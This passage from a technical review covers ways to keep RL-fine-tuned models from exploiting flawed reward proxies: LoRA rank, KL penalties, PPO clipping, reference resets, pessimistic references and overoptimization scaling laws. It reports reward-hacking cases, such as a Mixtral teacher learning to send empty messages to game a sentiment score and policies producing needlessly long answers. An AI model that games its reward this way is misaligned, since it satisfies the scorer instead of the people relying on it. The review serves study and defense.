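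Averaging also requires a starting model that can already do the task. When Le and colleagues moved their Llama reward model halfway back to its starting weights, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to 17 points below the small model's. The starting model had never learned to score responses, which may be why accuracy fell so far.

Lin and colleagues cite two other projects that use averaging in RLHF, both by Ramé and colleagues. One averages reward models to make the proxy itself more robust, and the other merges policies trained for different objectives.

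### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mainly to save memory. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains only an added matrix Δ*W* = *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of *r* = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA implicitly constrains the weights, because each matrix can change in only *r* independent directions. But it doesn't limit how far the weights move in those directions, so even a rank-1 adapter can move them far where the proxy is flat. Training on the proxy also determines the directions, whereas some methods project updates onto directions where the proxy is known to be accurate.

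If a low rank worked as a regularizer, forgetting would increase with rank, but Kaplan and colleagues found slightly less forgetting at rank 64 than at rank 16 (83.4% versus 81.4% on known facts outside training). In the reward-model experiments, cutting the rank from 16 to 8 helped Llama on unfamiliar datasets but hurt Qwen.

Rank can matter a great deal for whether training works at all. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers and no KL penalty:

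| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning reached 77.3%, so rank 1 was enough. The collapse at high rank depends on the training recipe. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size, which halved the number of updates, rank 64 also collapsed, and it did so again with a second random seed. They note that Schulman (2025) found no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. They used the same learning rate and other settings at every rank, and tuning these for each rank could move the threshold.

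The nominal rank is also a poor measure of how broad an update is. Kazakov and Javat computed the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the change, and found it was 4.7 at a nominal rank of 8 and only 18 at a nominal rank of 256.

This study shows that high ranks can make training unstable, which is a reason to choose the rank for stability and restrain the policy in some other way. It does not cover forgetting or learned proxies.

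### Image models: the path and the result

The usual penalty can fail in another way for models that generate images. Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed in which to move the image. To keep a fine-tuned model near the original, developers usually penalize the squared difference between the two models' velocities.

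Suppose a model turns half of all noise samples into images of cats and the other half into images of dogs. A new model that swaps the two halves produces the same distribution of images, but the velocity penalty is large because nearly every path has changed. With suitable weights on the steps, the penalty equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between their distributions of images. Some popular training methods use other weights, so their penalties are less closely related to the divergence between the image distributions.

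Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, keep the velocity penalty but add a reward that depends on the generated images. In one version, the reward for an image *x* is

average distance from *x* to the current model's other images − average distance from *x* to the original model's images

The first term rewards variety, and the second discourages drift. Another version rewards only variety, using a measure of visual similarity that matches human judgments.

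They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, arranging objects as a prompt describes and rendering written text. They compared models at the same task score, 0.96. In this table, "velocity penalty alone" uses the largest coefficient that still reached that score. Drift measures how far image features are from those of the original model, so lower is better.

| Method | Objects: drift | Objects: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
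|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Velocity penalty alone | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With the distance reward | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With the variety reward | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Both additions helped, and increasing the velocity coefficient couldn't have matched them because the model then failed to reach the target score. But they didn't restore most of the diversity lost on the object task. Passaro and colleagues treat drift and lost diversity as signs of reward hacking, but they didn't measure whether people preferred the images, so their evidence shows what the model preserves, not its true quality.

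Language models largely avoid this problem because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so KL compares output distributions directly. But the problem can return in models that write out their reasoning before answering, because KL on the full text also penalizes reaching the same answers by different reasoning.

### How to choose

The costs are easiest to compare for a model with eight billion parameters stored at two bytes each, so that one copy takes 16 GB:

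| Method | Extra memory during training | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 16 GB for the starting weights | Very little |
| EWC | 32 GB for the starting weights and their importance | One pass over sample data beforehand |
| Output or hidden-state penalty | 16 GB for the reference model | Running the reference model on every batch |
| Averaging | None, but the starting weights must be on disk | Very little |

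With LoRA, an output penalty needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter restores the reference model. Le and colleagues found that ANCHOR increased training time by 14% but did not increase peak memory. For the image models, the added rewards lengthened each training step by 3–9%. So memory and time are rarely good reasons to prefer a weight penalty.

For a policy trained against a flawed reward model, the choice rests mostly on the mathematics, because none of these studies compares a weight penalty with an output penalty and then checks the policies with a better judge than the proxy. An output penalty is the better default. L2-SP lets the optimizer change influential weights for little penalty, which makes exploits easy to reach, and EWC ignores interactions between weights. Because an output penalty directly constrains outputs only on the prompts where it is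 measured, the developer can also measure the KL on prompts without rewards, drawn from the other uses that the model should keep serving.

If the main worry is forgetting, averaging is worth trying on any finished run, since testing several values of α requires no retraining. The developer should choose α using the benchmarks where performance must be preserved and a measure of quality other than the training reward. For a reward model, which has no earlier scores to anchor, hidden-state anchoring has the best results so far, and L2-SP is a reasonable substitute. With either method, the test should include preference data from a source the reward model has never seen, because ANCHOR's failure with Qwen didn't show up on HelpSteer3 itself.

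## Choosing the reference and deciding when to move it

An output penalty protects only as well as its reference, as the flattery example in the section on quadratic penalties showed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that when the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy from improving much, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

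RLHF with PPO, the standard algorithm, uses the fixed initial model as one reference, to limit proxy error, and the latest policy as a second, to keep the updates stable.

### A limit on each update

Reinforcement learning uses samples from the current policy to predict how well a changed policy would do. The prediction ignores the fact that a changed policy ends up in different situations, so it is accurate only for small changes. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the error:

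true return ≥ predicted return − *C* × (largest KL in any situation), with *C* = 4*Mγ* / (1 − *γ*)²

Here *M* is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than average, and *γ* is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. A new policy that raises the right-hand side above the current return is certain to be an improvement. But if *M* is 1 and *γ* is 0.99, *C* is 39,600, and a KL of only 0.01 nats subtracts 396. Training with that penalty would take tiny steps. The paper's algorithm, TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the average KL:

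1. Sample actions from the current policy and estimate how good each one was.
2. Find the direction that raises the predicted return fastest for a given KL.
3. Move in that direction until the average KL from the current policy reaches the limit, 0.01 nats in the paper's experiments.
4. Make the result the current policy and start again.

With this limit, simulated robots learned to hop and walk, which they did not manage with a fixed penalty coefficient.

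In the theorem, "true return" means the true average of whatever reward the training uses. If that reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees only that the proxy keeps rising.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler substitute. For each sampled action, PPO takes the ratio *ρ* of its new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

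min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A* )

where *A* is the action's advantage and clip() replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and an action has a probability of 0.30. If the action was better than average, the objective stops rising once its probability passes 0.36. If it was worse than average, the objective stops rising below 0.24. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39.

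Clipping removes the incentive to move a sample's probability ratio past the limit, but it doesn't pull the policy back. Updates for other samples change the same weights and can still push the ratio well past the limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio is also a poor measure of distance for language models. PPO clips a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, but not one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, even though the second change has about 12 times the KL. Their replacement for ratio clipping limits an estimate of the divergence itself, which makes training faster and more stable.

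None of these limits controls how far the policy ends up from where it began. Suppose a policy picks the force on a robot's joint from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Moving the mean by *d* standard deviations gives a KL of *d*²/2, so a limit of 0.01 nats allows a move of 0.14 standard deviations. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14 standard deviations and the KL from the initial policy is 100 nats, even though the KLs of the separate updates add up to only 1 nat. PPO has the same weakness. If the one-in-a-million exploit from earlier sections is a single token, raising its probability by 20% per update takes it to 1% in 51 updates.

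### Resetting the reference

Only the fixed reference limits total drift, and some developers now move it too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy hardly changes any more. The remedy it describes is to replace the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer state. Training then continues with the KL penalty starting again from zero.

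The exponential rule for the best penalized policy shows what this does to the long-run protection. The first round leads to

π₁ ∝ π₀ *e*^(*r*/β)

The second round has the same reward and coefficient but uses π₁ as its reference:

π₂ ∝ π₁ *e*^(*r*/β) ∝ π₀ *e*^(2*r*/β)

Each further round multiplies by *e*^(*r*/β) again, so after *i* rounds

π*ᵢ* ∝ π₀ *e*^(*ir*/β) = π₀ *e*^(*r*/(β/*i*))

This is the best policy for a single round with a coefficient of β/*i*. Each reset of the reference therefore weakens the penalty a little more, even though the configured coefficient stays at β.

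Take the one-in-a-million exploit again, with a proxy score of 1 against 0 for everything else and a coefficient of 0.2:

| Round | Equivalent coefficient | Exploit's probability | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from initial model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

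By the fourth round the exploit dominates, but the KL from the latest reference has fallen back to 0.25 nats, which looks harmless. A developer who resets the reference should therefore also keep measuring the KL from the initial model.

The derivation assumes that every round reaches its optimum. Real rounds usually stop earlier, so resets weaken the penalty less than it predicts. A developer who plans four rounds and wants the long-run protection of a coefficient of 0.2 can use 0.8 in each round to be safe. The equivalence also covers only the end point, and the path there may matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) finds that resets lead to policies on which the reward model is more accurate.

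### References that follow gradually

A reference can also follow the policy smoothly. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, which after each step becomes

θ_ref ← *η* θ_ref + (1 − *η*) θ

with *η* slightly below 1. They analyse the case where the slope of the reward and the curvature of the KL stay constant. The distance between the policy and its reference then settles at a fixed value, provided the learning rate and the penalty aren't so large that it oscillates out of control. But a fixed distance from a moving reference means that the policy is still moving. Let *c* be the learning rate times β times the curvature of the KL along some direction. It follows from their formulas that the policy's speed in that direction settles at this fraction of its speed without a penalty:

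(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η* + *c*)

With a moving-average reference (*η* = 0.99) and a penalty coefficient of *c* = 0.01, the penalty halves the policy's speed. The policy covers the distance of about 525 unpenalized steps in its first 1,000 steps and keeps moving after that. With a fixed reference and the same coefficient, it would stop permanently after covering the distance of 100 unpenalized steps.

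The moving-average reference and a better estimate of the KL together raised a small model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, and another model's accuracy on questions that need a search engine from 29.7% to 45.8%. These tasks have reliable rewards, so the gains provide little evidence about how the changes would perform when the reward is flawed.

Zhang and Ba name two earlier methods with such a reference, WARP and trust-region DPO, both from 2024. Trust-region DPO moves the reference of direct preference optimization, either gradually or in jumps. DPO stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between their implied rewards, β ln(π/π_ref), matches people's preferences. A jump resets every implied reward to zero, so DPO adds the same preferences to what it has already learned. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the matching gap is 1. With β = 0.1, each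 full round then multiplies the odds of that response relative to the other by about 22,000. This is the same effect as the β/*i* result, but without a separate reward model.

### When a move is justified

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the hidden-state method of the same name, gradually removes the penalty entirely. The paper trains robot controllers on old data and then lets them learn by acting. Performance often collapses at that point because the network that estimates the value of actions is unreliable outside the old data. A KL penalty towards the pretrained policy prevents much of the collapse, and its coefficient then falls linearly to zero. The paper also bounds the total loss relative to the best policy. One term in the bound is the length of the penalized phase times the pretrained policy's shortfall, so lengthening that phase raises the bound more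 when the pretrained policy is worse.

Fading the penalty works there because the reward is correct and the weak component, the value estimates, improves as the robot acts. A frozen reward model does not improve, and it usually becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. A reset is therefore easiest to justify after people have judged samples from the newer policy and the developer has retrained the reward model on those judgments, because there is then evidence about the new reference's true quality. If the only reason for a reset is that the reward has stopped rising, the penalty may be working as intended.

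### Combining the two references

A PPO update must stay close to both the initial model and the latest policy. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (ICLR 2026), He, Qu and colleagues object to imposing these two constraints separately. As the latest policy moves away from the initial model, the region close to both shrinks, and they argue that this excludes good policies.

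Their alternative is a weighted sum of two penalties:

β [ *α* KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − *α*) KL(π ‖ π*ₜ*) ]

where π*ₜ* is the latest policy. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty whose reference is proportional to π₀^*α* π*ₜ*^(1−*α*), a blend of the two. The best policy in each round is

π*ₜ*₊₁ ∝ π₀^*α* π*ₜ*^(1−*α*) *e*^(*r*/β)

The first round multiplies the initial probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β). Each later round keeps a share 1 − *α* of the exponent and adds another *r*/β, so the exponent approaches *r*/(*α*β). In the long run, the method therefore behaves like an ordinary penalty towards the initial model with a coefficient of *α*β. When *α* is zero, the exponent grows without limit, as it does with resets. He and colleagues tried that setting and saw reward hacking. Answers grew needlessly long, and 8% never reached an end marker.

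This also weakens the argument about excluded policies. The limit around the latest policy stops the next update from reaching a distant policy, but many small updates can still reach it. The only policies that stay out of reach are those that the penalty towards the initial model rules out, as intended.

Their algorithm, DAR, fine-tunes the policy on its own samples, giving more weight to those with high rewards and those that the initial model finds likely. A 72-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results against the starting model:

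| Method | Summaries: wins | Helpful dialogue: wins | Harmless dialogue: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR's lead is large on summaries and negligible on harmless dialogue. The blended reference is not the only cause, because a version that combined the same two penalties with ordinary reinforcement learning was unstable and its reward collapsed. In the cleanest comparison, which added the second penalty to PPO and kept PPO's clipping, the win rate over the starting model rose from 80.9% to 90.4%. But that version also used a learning rate three times as high, and the model that supplied the rewards also judged the outputs.

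He and colleagues also plot reward against KL for a range of coefficients, and DAR reaches higher rewards at lower KL than the other methods. But the comparison favours DAR because it uses the blended KL, with 90% of the weight on the latest policy, while the other methods' KL is measured from the initial model. In the last row of the resets table, that weighting would reduce a drift of 13.8 nats to 1.6. The plotted reward also comes from the training annotator, so the plot shows that DAR optimizes the proxy efficiently, but not whether the policy is safer from the proxy's errors.

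### What an imitator leaves possible

Even a fixed reference may be less trustworthy than it looks. Pretraining makes a language model imitate human text, but *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to what people would write. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent. Yet a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the person.

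Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives each one a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. The imitator has watched the demonstrator's actions up to some point. Then an event *E* occurs that has never happened before. The theorem says that some policy comes as close as one likes to the highest possible proxy score from then on, while its KL from the imitator, over its whole remaining life, is at most about 0.69 nats for each bit in

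Δ = *d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*vξ*)

The *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *U* is the proxy, and *d* is a constant for the code of a search procedure. The search needs *vξ*, which is the target score times the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far.

The proof pairs every model of the demonstrator with a second model that behaves identically until *E* happens and then maximizes the proxy. The second model's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) of the first model's. Since *E* has never happened, no observation so far can distinguish the two models. When *E* does happen, the imitator therefore gives proxy-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). If Δ is 100 bits, switching to that behaviour permanently adds at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

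More data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the formula, and it matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The result matters only if a near-maximal proxy score is harmful and the event is simple to describe. It also assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real model is, so an experiment tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another was trained to play a teacher, with the positive sentiment of the student's replies as its reward. The KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

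The teacher learned to send empty messages, the student sent empty replies, and the sentiment classifier scored those replies a neutral 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of the budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With 10 nats, this happened only part of the time. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the untrained teacher won 89% of the time against the 20-nat policy and 85% against the 10-nat one. Silence was at least as frequent when the conversations were longer and the budget stayed the same, which is a reason to set budgets for whole episodes rather than per token.

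A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent in this way, so they infer that the policy is further from people than from Mixtral, which is plausible, though they didn't measure it. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern within a small budget, but it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is generally simple.

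Their remedy is a pessimistic reference. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. For example, with three plausible models:

| | Action A | Action B | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.0003 |
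| Pessimistic reference | 0.5 | 0.299 | 0 |

An ordinary imitator acts like an average of the plausible models and leaves the exploit possible, while the pessimistic reference rules it out. The method can make it as likely as one wishes that the true demonstrator is among the plausible models. When it is, the reference gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The KL from the reference is then at least as large as the KL from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second.

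But such a reference may permit too little. In the example, its probabilities add up to 0.799, and the remaining 0.201 is the probability that the system asks a person for help. This remainder grows as the plausible models disagree more. In the extreme case, every action has a probability of zero and no policy meets the budget. In theory, the requests become rare over time, but a useful action stays forbidden if the demonstrator might never take it. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such a reference for a large language model. An ensemble of models is the obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all its members may miss the same possibility.

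## Setting the strength of the penalty and testing it against early stopping

Even with a good reference, the penalty must be the right strength, and no formula gives the right coefficient because it depends on the scale of the rewards and on how wrong the proxy is. Researchers have instead measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference. The same measurements can show whether a penalty achieves anything that stopping the run earlier would not.

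### How quality changes with distance

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarization policies with a range of KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty got weaker, quality first rose and then fell, and the reward model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

Human judgments are too expensive for mapping this rise and fall in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled pairs of responses with this gold reward model and used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. They optimized using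 reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-*n* sampling, whose KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then declined. With *d* as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

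The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The other formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = *a*/2*b* for best-of-*n* and at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller *b* and about the same *a*, so their peaks were higher and further out. If *x* is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is *x*(2 − *x*) for best-of-*n* and *x*(1 − ln *x*) for reinforcement learning, whatever the constants are:

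| KL compared with the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Worse than the initial policy |

The top of the curve is broad, so a developer who gets the KL budget wrong by a factor of two loses little. Larger errors matter more, and setting the budget too high is worse than setting it too low by the same factor.

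A KL budget measured on a small policy may also work for a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that a six-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but both peaked at almost the same KL. They tried only these two sizes. A budget doesn't carry over between optimization methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, about ten times as much according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*.

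### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several KL penalties. When they plotted gold score against KL, the penalized and unpenalized runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty only made the run level off earlier on that curve. In this setup, the penalty did no better than stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL, and Gao and colleagues call its effect "akin to early stopping".

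The penalty raised the *proxy* score at a given KL, as the mathematics predicts. The best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy score of any policy at its distance, by the same argument that links a Tikhonov penalty to a distance limit. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective limits KL, so the optimizer gets less proxy reward per nat. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. A developer who plotted only proxy reward against KL would have concluded that the penalty was a clear success.

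An appendix to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A KL limit shrinks the set of policies the optimizer may choose from, but the optimizer still maximizes the same wrong proxy within that set.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults. PPO also restrains each update, so even their runs without a KL penalty were regularized. They noticed that this indirect restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and said they didn't know why.

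*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge and used gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, as the gold judge. Every policy over-optimized at KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which cover the usual range. They didn't test stronger penalties, which might have prevented this.

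However, Ackermann and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference and lowered the coefficient in stages, to β/*i* in round *i*. This did notably better than a fixed coefficient, though not as well as resetting the reference, which has the same theoretical end point. The single curve that Gao and colleagues found therefore does not hold in general, and a developer has to test whether a particular penalty improves on it.

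### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO can over-optimize a proxy even though it uses no separate reward model. They also tested two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use other loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty coefficients for each method, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

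The win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fits these results too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in *d*, the square root of the KL, fits about as well, so the data support a rise and fall but not one exact formula for it. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimize almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

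With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate after training on only a quarter of the data. A developer who trained for one full pass, as is common, would have gone past the peak. They could not have detected it from the training statistics, because neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences was closely related to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to flat directions in the loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each half of the time. If the reference makes these two equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as for 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and it doesn't stop probability from moving to the response that nobody judged. Raising β doesn't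 help, because DPO's loss has no separate KL term and depends on the reference only through the responses in the data.

### How the budget should grow with the data

More comparisons make a proxy more accurate, which should allow a larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no simple rule for the benefit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

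The derivation assumes a simple model in which each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction *p* of the responses are suitable. The reference policy chooses among the suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ.

The first part of the derivation limits what a KL budget *K* can buy. For any quantity *f*, a standard inequality says that

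mean of *f* under the new policy ≤ *K* + ln( mean of *e*^*f* under the reference )

Let *f* be *t*(*R* − μ), where *R* is the reward of the chosen response and *t* is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term is then *t*²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by *t* gives

gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ √(2*K*)

The second part limits what the data can buy. A dataset of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. It reveals nothing about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the suitable responses in the data, and a similar calculation shows that this gains at most σ √(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). Together,

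gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( *K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*) ) )

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, some proxy gets within a constant factor of this limit. For large datasets the useful budget is therefore roughly ln(*pM*), where *pM* is the effective number of comparisons per prompt:

| Effective comparisons per prompt | Useful budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain (standard deviations) |
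|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

With a hundred times as much data, the developer can justify raising the budget from 6.9 to 11.5 nats, which raises the ceiling by 29%. The ceiling stays at 3.7 if the developer collects the data without raising the budget, or raises the budget without collecting more data.

In the model, that unjustified increase in the budget brings no benefit but does no harm. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. A real reward model is not ideal in this way, so the extra budget can lower the true reward, as the declining curves show.

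Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used the gold model to label up to 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-*n*, with *n* up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential rule for the best KL-penalized policy.

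With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to *M* or its square root fit much worse. A straight line in ln *M* fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two fits are similar because ln *M* only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is nearly straight over such a short range.

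This is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly. It is weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. There were also no human labels and no policy training. The extra comparisons came from new prompts, so how much they helped on any one prompt depended on how well the proxy generalized, which the theory summarizes as *p*.

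The law therefore gives the budget's scaling with the number of comparisons, but not its absolute size. Nobody knows *p* for a real dataset. Even when *p* is 1, some proxy is guaranteed to be able to use the budget only up to about ln √(2*M*), which is 3.8 nats for 1,000 comparisons, about half the figure in the table. PPO also uses more KL than the efficient policies in the theory. A developer can measure the peak once and use the law to plan the next round. For best-of-*n*, ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly 1.2 to 2.3 more nats, but for PPO the developer should measure the peak again.

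### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

Once a developer has a KL budget in mind, the simplest way to reach it is to try several fixed coefficients and see where each run ends up. However, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. They therefore wrote a controller that adjusts the coefficient after each batch:

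error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 10, the relative error is 0.25. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after 35 batches.

*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a more elaborate version. Its controller also responds to the accumulated error, which corrects a persistent offset, and to the change in the error, which reduces overshooting. It aims to keep the model 0.15 nats per token from the reference, with β between 0.001 and 100. A small per-token target can still allow a large total, since a 500-token answer at this target is 75 nats from the reference.

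Controllers can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive control in which the reward began to fall midway. The policy had already moved far from the initial model, and the growing KL term then dominated the reward.

A more basic problem is that a controller weakens the penalty whenever the policy's KL is below the target, which pushes the policy further from the reference model even if its quality has already peaked. Kwa and colleagues worry that a policy held at a target KL may use it for ever more extreme exploits, and that concern applies here too. A developer who wants the target to be only an upper limit can prevent the controller from lowering β below its starting value.

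Some teams use KL only to discard bad runs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and dropped every run that ended above 20 nats, because such runs had tended to produce repetitive text. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a run when its KL grows too fast, or its training reward falls too fast, for several steps in a row. These rules save computation and catch unstable training, but they can miss ordinary over-optimization, in which the KL grows smoothly and the reward keeps rising.

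### Finding the peak

Only labels from something better than the proxy can locate the peak. A workable procedure is:

1. Train one run with a weak penalty or none, and save checkpoints at increasing distances, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats.
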